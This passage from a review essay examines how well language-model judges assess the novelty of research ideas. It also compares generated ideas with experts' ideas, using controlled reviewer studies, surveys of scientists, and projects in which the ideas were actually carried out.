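The judges did reasonably well at comparing two human ideas, but that test should have been easy because it paired some of the conference's best papers with some of its worst. Five of the six judges did worse when one of the two ideas was generated by a model. GPT-5.1 was the most accurate judge of human ideas, but its score dropped by 20 points. A researcher who chose it for its record on human papers would have ended up with one of the weaker judges of generated ideas.

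The last two columns show how much the results depend on the prompt. The two prompts are nearly identical, but only one says that reviewers for a top AI conference found one idea novel and the other not. Removing this statement took GPT-5.4 from 94.8% to slightly below chance and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so these changes reveal errors whether or not the assumption about generated ideas holds.

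Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Compared with the prompt that only asks which idea is novel, mentioning reviewers raised accuracy by 6 to 49 points on the mixed pairs, but by only 1 to 11 points when both ideas were human. Compared with the standard prompt, it raised accuracy by 7 to 23 points on the mixed pairs and changed it by no more than 1.3 points on the human ones. Mentioning reviewers probably helped the models identify the real conference paper rather than judge which idea was more novel. Writing style can't be the whole explanation, since the pattern remained after Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea in a common format. But an idea written from only the name of a field is likely to be vaguer than a real paper, whatever its format.

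The prompt also matters in tournaments between agents, where there is no human paper to recognise. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas by Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38.3% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers, so changing the prompt reversed the result. But the GPT judges' figures moved by at most 5.2 points on these pairs.

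### Too strict or too lenient

The judges also assessed ideas one at a time, deciding whether each was novel enough for a top conference. Sternlicht and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine missed ideas and false alarms, and readers can use these to estimate how many ideas each judge accepted. They also tested two purpose-built checkers. The AI Scientist's checker searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds. The Idea Novelty Checker, from Shahid and colleagues, retrieves papers, filters and reranks them, and compares the idea with the top ten. The table covers only the human papers.

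| Judge | Novel papers accepted, of 154 | Unoriginal papers accepted, of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompt only | 128 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt only | 69 | 10 |
| AI Scientist's checker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 140 | 83 |
| AI Scientist's checker with GPT-5.4 | 28 | 9 |
| Idea Novelty Checker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 143 | 105 |
| Idea Novelty Checker with GPT-5.4 | 144 | 113 |

So the errors go in both directions. GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the papers that reviewers had praised as original. The AI Scientist's checker was lenient when run with one model and extremely strict with the other. The Idea Novelty Checker accepted nearly three-quarters or more of the unoriginal papers with either model, as one would expect from its rule that a single core difference is enough to make an idea novel. Part of its poor result therefore comes from applying a lower standard than conference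 reviewers do, rather than from missing earlier work.

On this test, GPT-5.4 accepted none of the 154 generated ideas, and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about four. Yet in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, released in June 2026, models consistently rated generated research questions as highly novel. They favored the generated questions even more strongly when comparing them directly with questions based on the authors' own papers, while experts preferred the authors' questions.

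The instructions may explain some of the difference. In their standard prompt, Sternlicht and colleagues tell the judge not to give credit for stringing together common methods. Without this warning and two related ones, every judge was 5 to 13 points less accurate at comparing human with generated ideas, but accuracy on pairs of human ideas fell by at most 3 points. Generated ideas often combine familiar parts, and judges seem to count these combinations as new unless told to discount them.

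### What retrieval changed

Giving judges earlier papers, to make up for gaps in their knowledge of the literature, clearly helped only two of the six models that Sternlicht and colleagues tested. Each judge received five abstracts per idea. On pairs of a human and a generated idea, this raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 10.7 points each. The accuracy of the other four changed by between −4.2 and +0.3 points, which could be chance.

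When GPT-5.4 judged ideas one at a time, the retrieved papers made it more lenient. It accepted about 81 of the 154 novel papers instead of 70, but also about 8 generated ideas instead of none. Sternlicht and colleagues read the model's reasoning in ten cases where retrieval had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

One generated idea was to learn a shared representation of taste and smell from images, text, sound and molecular structure. With no papers for comparison, GPT-5.4 correctly identified it as a broad combination of known parts. Given five papers, none of which covered the whole combination, it called the idea novel, treating the five abstracts as if they were the entire literature. In another case, reviewers had praised a paper for combining two mathematical tools. Given one earlier paper on each tool, GPT-5.4 dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

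The prompt probably made both mistakes more likely, because it instructed the judge to assess novelty in relation to the papers provided. Sternlicht and colleagues also excluded anything published after March 1, 2025, more than six months before the conference deadline, to keep early versions of the submissions out of the search results. This removed other recent work that a reviewer could have known about, so retrieval might help more in normal use than it did here.

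They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger searcher, with no limit on the number of searches. On a combined measure of accuracy, it still scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts. Better searching did not make up for the difficulty of interpreting the search results.

### Ideas that announce their own novelty

A judge that can't verify whether an idea is new may rely on claims of novelty in the text. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked for this effect in 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, a national research assessment. They listed 282 three-word phrases that signal a claim of novelty, such as "the first evidence" and "a novel mechanism", and found at least one in about 17.5% of the abstracts.

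ChatGPT models scored each article from its title and abstract on the assessment's scale of 1 to 4. Articles with a novelty phrase averaged 0.080 to 0.106 points higher for overall quality across the four broad research areas. The difference was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, for example, it was 0.116 points for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour.

Kousha and Thelwall caution that the phrases may not have caused the higher scores. Authors who write that they "report the first" case of something may be telling the truth, in which case a higher originality score is correct. Abstract length could also explain part of the difference, because longer abstracts have more room for such phrases and tend to get higher scores from ChatGPT anyway.

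Articles with novelty phrases ranked higher under ChatGPT than under the expert scores in 33 of 34 fields. This comparison is hard to interpret, because the experts' scores for individual articles no longer exist and each article got its department's average score instead. Even a perfect judge would rank a department's most original articles above that average, and those may well be the articles with novelty phrases.

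Experiments that change the wording are better evidence of cause. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which models rewrote 120 conference submissions to make their claims of novelty bolder or more cautious. Five model reviewers generally scored the bolder versions higher and the cautious ones lower, though the size of the effect varied by model. The scores were for whole papers, but the same could easily happen with generated ideas. Every idea from the Chain-of-Ideas agent, for instance, comes with a claim of novelty. Researchers could measure the effect by removing these claims and judging the ideas again.

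### What helps

The evidence that searching before judging helps is mixed. Shahid and colleagues report that the Idea Novelty Checker agreed with experts about 13% more than existing approaches. But they had only 67 ideas with agreed labels and tested on 32 of them, so a single idea changes the agreement rate by about 3 percentage points. In the much larger test by Sternlicht and colleagues, even the cheapest plain prompt beat both purpose-built checkers, by 8 to 29 points. Four of the people who built the Idea Novelty Checker also worked on that study, which makes the unfavourable result more believable.

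The choice of model affected accuracy more than retrieval did. On pairs of human and generated ideas, Claude Opus 4.6 was 31 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gap about three times the largest gain from retrieval. More reasoning barely improved accuracy.

Another option is to make the judge quote the passage in an earlier paper that describes the same step. None of these studies measures the effect of quotation alone, but a person can check a quoted passage in minutes. An explanation without a quotation is much weaker evidence. Schopf and Färber (2026) tested models on 1,381 research ideas with expert judgments in *Is this Idea Novel?* and found that the models' reasoning resembled the experts', but their verdicts were often wrong. Quotation is better for showing that an idea is old than that it is new, because a judge who finds nothing to quote may have missed the relevant paper.

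Training on experts' ratings has produced some of the larger gains. Bao and colleagues' survey of scientists, which also appeared as *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), found that retrieval helped only marginally. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat leading models by up to 27%, though that figure isn't specific to novelty. Ratings also go out of date, so a judge trained on what experts found original in 2024 will have learned some standards that no longer apply.

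It is also worth testing a judge on one's own ideas before trusting it. Liu and Zhai suggest adding a paper to the pool of earlier work and checking that its novelty score falls, which needs no expert labels. Asking the same question in two or three different ways takes just as little effort, and would have exposed GPT-5.4's reversals. Wiggers (2026), in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, notes that the Allen Institute has released the program that built its labelled test set, so researchers can build new ones from reviews that no model has seen.

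## How generated ideas compare with experts' ideas on paper

The best evidence on whether generated ideas match experts' ideas comes from studies with human judges, because model judges are unreliable, especially on novelty.

### The first large controlled comparison

In September 2024, Si and colleagues released the first large study in which experts rated human and generated ideas side by side. They limited the ideas to prompting, which means improving an existing language model's results by changing its instructions. Prompting has produced influential methods, such as chain-of-thought prompting, and needs little hardware, so other researchers could later carry out the ideas.

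Each of the 49 writers chose one of seven topics (bias, coding, safety, multilingual work, factual accuracy, mathematics or uncertainty), and the agent wrote an idea on the same topic. Without this matching, the model might have picked safer topics than a person would, and reviewers would then have been comparing topics rather than ideas. Both sides followed the same template, and a model rewrote every proposal in the same style.

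The writers came from 26 institutions and had published 12 papers each on average. Of the 79 reviewers, 72 had already reviewed for a major AI conference or journal. Twenty-four reviewers were also writers, but nobody reviewed their own idea. Each idea received two to four reviews, and every reviewer judged at least one human and one generated idea without knowing which was which. A review took 32 minutes on average.

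The reviewers compared three groups of 49 ideas: the human ideas, those the agent had ranked highest, and those the first author picked by hand from the agent's output. The third group was meant to show how good the agent's ideas could be with better selection. Seventeen ideas were in both generated groups. The table gives average scores out of 10 across the 298 reviews.

| Criterion | Human ideas | Agent's own selection | Selected by hand |
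|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues analysed the scores in three ways: treating each review as a separate result, averaging the reviews of each idea, and comparing the scores that each reviewer gave to the different groups. Both generated groups scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ideas in all three analyses. The agent's own selection scored significantly higher for excitement in two of them, and did not differ significantly from the human ideas on the other three criteria.

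The lead in novelty is real but moderate. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a random review of a generated idea would have a higher novelty score than one of a human idea about 62% of the time. Both groups' average scores are below 6, the score for an idea that is probably different enough for a new paper.

The two groups may still differ on the other criteria, even though the study found no significant difference there. The 95% interval for the difference in overall score runs from about 0.3 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.6 in favour of the agent's. For feasibility, it runs from about 0.8 points in favour of the human ideas to 0.2 in favour of the agent's, so the generated ideas could be noticeably less feasible without this study detecting it.

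### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the writers had too little time and, by their own account, submitted ideas that were only about average for them. Si and colleagues accept this. The writers had a reason to try hard, because the five best ideas earned $1,000 bonuses, but they didn't have months to think.

The agent also had an advantage in selection, because it chose from about 200 distinct ideas per topic while each writer submitted one. The comparison is fair as a test of how people would use an agent, which can easily produce many ideas, but less fair as a test of whether a typical generated idea is as good as a typical human one.

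The restriction to prompting further limits how far the result generalizes. Si and colleagues defend it as a compromise between realism and what they could ask of so many volunteers. But prompting projects can be single new tricks that take a few weeks to try, and models have seen many examples of them in training. The result is weak evidence about fields where a good idea depends on knowing what a particular instrument can measure.

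Reviewers may also have overrated the novelty of the generated ideas. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new. But half an hour leaves little time for a search, and Gupta and Pruthi later found unacknowledged copies among generated documents, some of which came from this agent. Si and colleagues acknowledge that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and propose a follow-up in which researchers carry out both the generated ideas and the experts' ideas.

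### Ideas for group leaders

Most of Si and colleagues' reviewers were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) used more senior judges, 110 group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation. All but six worked at natural science institutes. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study on November 9, 2026, according to Frontier's page about it (2026).

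Gu and Krenn's system, SciMuse, gives GPT-4 the titles of recent papers by two researchers and asks for a surprising joint project. For two-thirds of the ideas, it also supplies a pair of concepts from a network based on 58 million papers. Group leaders each rated 48 ideas for projects with an unnamed colleague on a scale from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40. The most common rating was 1, which 36.7% of the ideas received, while 24.9% received a 4 or 5. The concept network did not raise the ratings. Ideas averaged 2.35 when the concepts came from pairs that a model predicted would be highly cited, 2.45 when the pairs were random, and 2.41 when GPT-4 saw only the titles. Zhao, Lin and colleagues did not run this kind of test on the concept network in Deep Ideation.

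The 24.9% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many human ideas would interest the same people. Gu and Krenn therefore had seven doctoral students write 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, all in fields related to physics. The students received the same kind of information as the model, and had ten minutes per idea and no internet access. The group leaders rated these ideas alongside 160 from GPT-5.2 without knowing the source of each.

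The students' ideas averaged 2.47 and GPT-5.2's averaged 2.58. GPT-4's ideas for the same six people had averaged 2.50. The 95% interval for the difference between GPT-5.2 and the students runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the study is too small to show which had the better ideas. Gu and Krenn describe the comparison as a sanity check. Ten minutes of a student's time is a low standard, and the models could draw on everything they had learned in training.

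The ratings also measure interest, which is narrower than quality. Gu and Krenn define an interesting idea as one that attracts enough curiosity to merit further thought, even if it is currently impractical. Ratings were lower when the two researchers paired for an idea worked in more distant fields. This could mean that interdisciplinary ideas are less interesting, or that people prefer ideas close to their own work.

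### Published papers as the standard

Generated ideas do worse against work that has already been published. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) had a model turn the abstract of each of 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025 into a problem statement that left out the solution. Other models then proposed solutions without searching the literature, and revised them using their own criticism and that of a second model.

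Mishra and colleagues compared some of the solutions in pairs, without labels showing where each came from. The original abstracts won 17 matches and lost 1. The best automated entry, in which GPT-OSS-120B both wrote and criticised the solutions, won 14 and lost 5.

The abstracts won 94% of their matches, but they played only 18, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 99%. They also faced four different opponents, some of them weak, so the overall win rate doesn't show how close the best opponent came. Its Elo rating was only 68 points lower, which implies that it would win about 40% of its matches against the abstracts. The abstracts also had an advantage because they were written after the experiments and often mention the results. Judges could also have recognised some of the papers.

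A model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was much more positive. Under its strict standard, it rated about 74% of the same entry's solutions as both feasible and complete. This is consistent with the human verdicts, because a workable solution can still be worse than the published one. But GPT-OSS-120B was judging its own solutions, so the figure deserves little weight.

Zhong and colleagues made a larger comparison in IdeaTaste. They gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared the proposals with papers from 2026 in four areas of computer science. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told the source. Each proposal and paper received two reviews. The scores below are out of 100.

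| Criterion | 2026 papers | Generated proposals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | −4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | −8.7 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | −11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | −20.3 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 | −10.9 |

The gap is widest on expected success, where Si and colleagues had found a slight, non-significant lead for the generated ideas. One likely reason is that the published methods, like those in Real Paper, had already worked in experiments. Reviewers also guessed the origin of most generated proposals correctly, so a general distrust of model-written proposals could explain part of the gap.

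Scores varied widely between models. Proposals from Llama 4 Scout scored 22.5 overall, while those from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the papers on contribution, 63.5 to 54.0, but lower on feasibility and expected success. With only 16 proposals per model, the lead on contribution could be due to chance.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether proposals that resemble no 2026 paper are good ideas that people had overlooked. These proposals scored 26 points lower on expected success than papers with no generated counterpart, while proposals that matched a paper scored 15 points lower than the papers they matched. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas are mostly weaker rather than overlooked. However, Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model and received the lowest ratings, so resemblance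 to human research is a poor way to rank models by quality.

### What kinds of ideas models propose

A set of ideas can be repetitive even when the individual ideas are good. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the kinds of ideas that people and models produce. The study used 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the multidisciplinary journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, and each proposed its own idea.

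GPT-5.4-mini classified every idea by motivation and by method, using seven categories for each. The generated ideas and the experts' ideas differed most in the categories for connecting or combining existing work.

| Kind of idea | Published papers | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: separate lines of work need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

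To summarise the difference, Chen, Zhao and Cohan use the total variation distance. If P(c) is the share of human ideas in category c and Q(c) is the model's share, the distance is:

½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|

To match the human distribution of motivations, 34.8% of the ideas from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest model, would have to change category, compared with 52.1% of those from GPT-OSS-120B, the furthest.

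Two of the models showed the same habit in a closer analysis. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each idea to one sentence, and the main verb was "integrate" or similar in 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.4% of the human ones. For "replace", the figures were 0.9% and 9.1%. The librarian idea from earlier is typical of the models, since it joins eye tracking to the problem of false references. A researcher would more often find the faulty step in an existing reference checker and replace it.

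IdeaTaste contains a similar example. Some language models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which ones to use for each word. Loading experts that are not already in fast memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the router to favour experts it had used recently. One generated proposal was to leave the model unchanged and add a system to predict which experts it would need and load them early. Another was to retrain the router, so language models can propose this kind of change, even if they do so less often.

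The instructions may have encouraged combinations, because they told the models to look for gaps across the papers. But the models still favoured combinations with other prompts, and replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers did not bring them closer to the human distribution. A more serious problem is that the human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each model's 11,683 ideas are more like the work of a single author, who would also have favourite approaches. The results are therefore good evidence that a field relying on a few models would get a narrower range of ideas, but not that a model's range is narrower than one person's.

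The researchers also knew far more than four to eight abstracts could contain. Failed experiments often reveal which part of a method needs replacing, and the models had no experience of failed experiments.

Bao and colleagues had 26 models write hypotheses about puzzles from recent preprints and measured how similar the hypotheses were. Hypotheses from the 19 models that answer without extended reasoning clustered together, while those from the seven reasoning models were about as varied as the human authors' hypotheses. Chen, Zhao and Cohan, however, found that turning on extended reasoning narrowed the range of ideas from two models. The share of ideas about connecting separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

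The two findings can both be true, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the texts were in meaning, while Chen, Zhao and Cohan counted types of argument. For example, ten proposals to combine methods could concern ten unrelated subjects. Two models are too few to show how reasoning affects models in general.

The 26 models almost never proposed a substantive null hypothesis. Such a hypothesis predicts that an effect others expect does not exist, for example that a widely used supplement makes no difference to recovery. Only 0.8% of the preprints proposed one, but every model proposed them much less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where a preprint proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Systems that searched the web rarely proposed one either.

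Bao and colleagues suggest that models propose few null hypotheses partly because journals publish few null results, which leaves few in the training data. Training models to please users could also discourage null hypotheses, but models without this training did not consistently propose more of them. Null hypotheses are too rare to affect the average quality of ideas much, but a field that depended on models for its ideas would have fewer tests of whether accepted effects are real.

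### What scientists would pursue

Bao and colleagues also ran by far the largest survey of expert opinion. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited the scientists who wrote them, of whom 6,749 took part. Each received five generated hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

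These scientists knew the puzzles best, but they also knew that the hypotheses came from models, and they did not rate any human hypotheses for comparison. The survey therefore shows which generated ideas they preferred, but not whether those ideas are as good as the scientists' own.

The scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true. Each extra point they gave a hypothesis for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, even though their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability were no lower.

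Model judges' scores for the hypotheses had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any criterion. The model judges gave almost everything a fairly high mark, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. The model judges also rated generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 with DeepSeek-R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers who relied on these judges would conclude that models are more original than scientists, but nothing in the scientists' ratings supports that.

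The small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings did better. In biology, its choice between hypotheses matched the scientist's preference 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science version scored 64% for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Independent reviewers of conference submissions agreed with each other 61.0% of the time. Bao and colleagues say that their model exceeds this human level, but the reviewers were judging whole papers, not hypotheses.

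### Why the verdicts differ

The four direct comparisons differ most obviously in where the human ideas came from.

| Study | Human ideas | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Written to order within ten days | 79 researchers | Generated ideas more novel, no clear difference overall |
| Gu and Krenn | Written to order in ten minutes | 6 group leaders | No clear difference |
| Mishra and colleagues | Abstracts of accepted papers | The study's own authors | Human abstracts won 17 of 18 |
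| Zhong and colleagues | Papers from 2026 | 11 reviewers | Papers ahead by 11 points out of 100 |

Generated ideas match or beat ideas that people write on request, but lose to published ones. This could happen even if a model's ideas were as good as researchers' ideas overall, because researchers' better ideas are more likely to become papers. If only the best quarter did, a random published idea would be better than a random generated one 87.5% of the time.

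Ideas from published papers don't always beat generated ones, however. Li and colleagues' agent came close to their Real Paper baseline, and Deep Ideation's proposals did as well as ideas from accepted papers. In both cases, the judges read a model's summary of the human idea, which may have left out some of the details that make a published method convincing.

Selection can also favour generated ideas. When Si and colleagues' first author replaced the agent's ranking with his own choices, the average overall score rose by 0.49 points, nearly three times the agent's original lead over the human ideas. Gu and Krenn had GPT-4o rank 2,996 of their ideas in an Elo tournament. Of the top five, about 46% had received a 4 or 5 from the group leaders, compared with about 24% of all the ideas. A small neural network that used only data from the concept network, not the ideas themselves, reached 49%.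 So a researcher who reads only a shortlist will get a better impression of generated ideas than the averages suggest, though about half the shortlist would still not interest them much.

The quality of the ideas also depends on the model. In IdeaTaste, the best and worst models were 24 points apart, more than twice the average gap between models and people. Most of the models in these comparisons were old, small or built for speed, so the results may underestimate what the strongest current models can do. But newer models are not better on every measure. Experts in Ideation Arena rated GPT-5.1 464 points above GPT-4o, while the group leaders in Gu and Krenn's study found GPT-5.2's ideas hardly more interesting than GPT-4's. Newer models may have improved more at working out a detailed method than at finding an interesting subject.

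The effect of the field is harder to isolate. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study rated generated hypotheses lowest in social science, but the differences between fields were small. In medicine, a 2026 clinical study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found no significant difference between models alone and researchers alone, while researchers helped by a model did best. The direct comparisons all used different baselines and judges, so we can't tell from them whether models do relatively better in computer science than in physics.

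The studies also asked judges different questions. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated proposals much as they would for a conference, and their overall scores depended heavily on novelty and hardly at all on feasibility. Bao and colleagues asked scientists what they would work on themselves, and the probability of success mattered more than twice as much as novelty. Generated ideas did best on novelty in Si and colleagues' study and worst on expected success in IdeaTaste. The same set of ideas could therefore impress reviewers but contain few that a scientist would choose to work on.

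## What happens when the ideas are tested

The reviewers in the 2024 Stanford study scored plans that nobody had carried out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether their scores would hold up by recruiting 43 researchers to turn 43 of those ideas into finished projects. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and the agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had generated the other 24.

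### Carrying out the ideas

Each researcher named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing its source. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. The work took 103 hours on average. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews, four or five for most projects.

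The table gives the average scores out of 10. Effectiveness is a prediction in the "before" columns and a judgment of the actual results in the "after" columns.

| Criterion | Human, before | Human, after | Change | Generated, before | Generated, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
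| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The generated ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four criteria.

Si and colleagues looked for the reason in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers of the plans had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a generated idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Almost all the reviewers of the finished projects considered the results. One noted that "Empathetic Cascading Networks", a generated idea, was not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of the projects also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which reviewers of the plans had almost entirely overlooked.

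Human ideas faced the same scrutiny, so scrutiny doesn't fully explain why the generated ideas' scores fell further. Those scores probably had further to fall because reviewers had expected the generated ideas to be much more effective, which the experiments did not bear out. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. In the reviews of finished projects, novelty scores had a correlation of 0.71 with excitement scores, so disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original too.

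Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean. The 24 generated ideas started at 6.00 for effectiveness, while the full groups of generated ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, below the 5.13 average for all 49. If those differences came from luck in the first reviews, a second round of reviews would have brought the two groups about 0.8 points closer without any experiments. That is less than half of the 1.83-point difference between the falls in the two groups' scores. For novelty, the same calculation gives almost no narrowing.

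The researchers made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each generated one. One generated plan called for a dataset that does not exist. More seriously, six generated plans included having people rate the results, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. The proposed study with native speakers was a major reason for the high excitement scores of "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", and a reviewer of the finished paper then criticised the lack of manual evaluation. It is partly fair to hold this against the idea, because the agent's instructions had asked for projects that people could finish in three months. Leaving out these six ideas hardly changes the results.

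After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher on every criterion, but this is weak evidence that they were better. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate result, the human lead is significant on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, since one unlucky project can receive five low scores. When each project's reviews are averaged, leaving 43 results, none of the differences is significant. The 95% interval for the difference in effectiveness, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from roughly 0.4 points in favour of the generated ideas to 1.7 in favour of the human ones. The study therefore shows that the generated ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse. Both groups' overall averages were below 4, the score that means rejection from a major conference on the reviewers' form.

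The two groups of projects also differed in ways that random assignment did not remove. Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each generated one. Another 23 people signed up but did not finish, one because the idea was too vague and the rest for personal reasons. If people were more likely to quit when a project was failing, the finished projects came from better ideas, on average, than the full set people started with. However, reviewers gave the two groups nearly equal marks for code quality and for faithfulness to the original plan, so differences in execution probably weren't large.

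The overall scores before and after testing were also barely correlated, at 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for generated ones. The correlation for excitement about generated ideas was −0.32, but with 24 ideas it would have to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero. Noise in both sets of scores would hide some of any real relationship, but there is no sign that choosing the ideas with the highest initial scores would have led to the best projects.

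### Predicting which method will win

Comparing pairs of ideas might work better than scoring them, and the comparisons can be checked against measured results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave judges a research goal and two methods, for example two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and asked which one performed better on a set of benchmarks. They took the methods and results from conference papers, drawing each pair from a single paper's results because differences in set-up could distort a comparison between papers. The winner was the method that performed better on most of at least three benchmarks. Human annotators then checked the test set over four rounds, and the rate of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

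A model's training data might include which idea in a pair won, so Wen and colleagues took several precautions. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs came out after June 1, 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. The system's literature search returned only papers from before that date, and the descriptions of the ideas left out all results.

Even with retrieved papers, GPT-4.1 was right only 51.9% of the time, and the reasoning model o3 was about the same. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 reached 77.0%. A judge saw each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a mistake. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25%, so a score near 50% may understate the untrained models' ability.

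Twenty-five experts in natural language processing attempted 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each pair. The majority chose correctly on 22 of them (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the human score only to 60.0%. Individual experts sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues liken to agreement between conference reviewers. But the experts agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people guessing at random would side with theirs 69% of the time.

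With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the experts' accuracy runs from about 35% to 63%, so they may have had some skill, and the system's lead over them could be partly chance. The system did much better on the full set, so these pairs were also harder than average.

The trained system was about as accurate when the older method won as when the newer one did, so it wasn't simply choosing the newer method, which usually wins in the paper that introduces it. Wen and colleagues also had a model propose other shortcuts the system might be using, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% where it did not. The system may rely on such shortcuts somewhat, but they can't account for most of its success.

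In the final test, the system had to predict whether ideas from the execution study, whose results were unpublished, would beat their baselines. It was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). The result is encouraging but inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from 47% to 78%, and always predicting the more common outcome would also score above 50% unless the outcomes were evenly split. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success* (title shortened) is a later attempt at the same problem.

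This 2026 study found that small models trained on leaderboard results made forecasts at least as good as those of frontier models, but it did not establish how much such forecasts would help an ideation agent choose ideas.

These results weaken the case for treating expert preference as the standard. If experts can hardly tell which of two serious methods will work, a judge that matches their choices perfectly would do no better. GPT-4o's 74.9% agreement with the experts in Idea Arena is evidence that it tends to favor the ideas they favor, but not that it can pick ideas that work. Preference is a more reasonable standard for significance, which depends partly on what other researchers would want to use. Experts are also probably better at rejecting hopeless proposals than these figures suggest, because every method in the test was good enough to appear in a published comparison.

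More test results would help, and some are becoming easier to collect. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a program that implements hundreds of generated ideas for training language models and runs them in parallel, so that the results can guide later ideas.

### Agents that run the whole project

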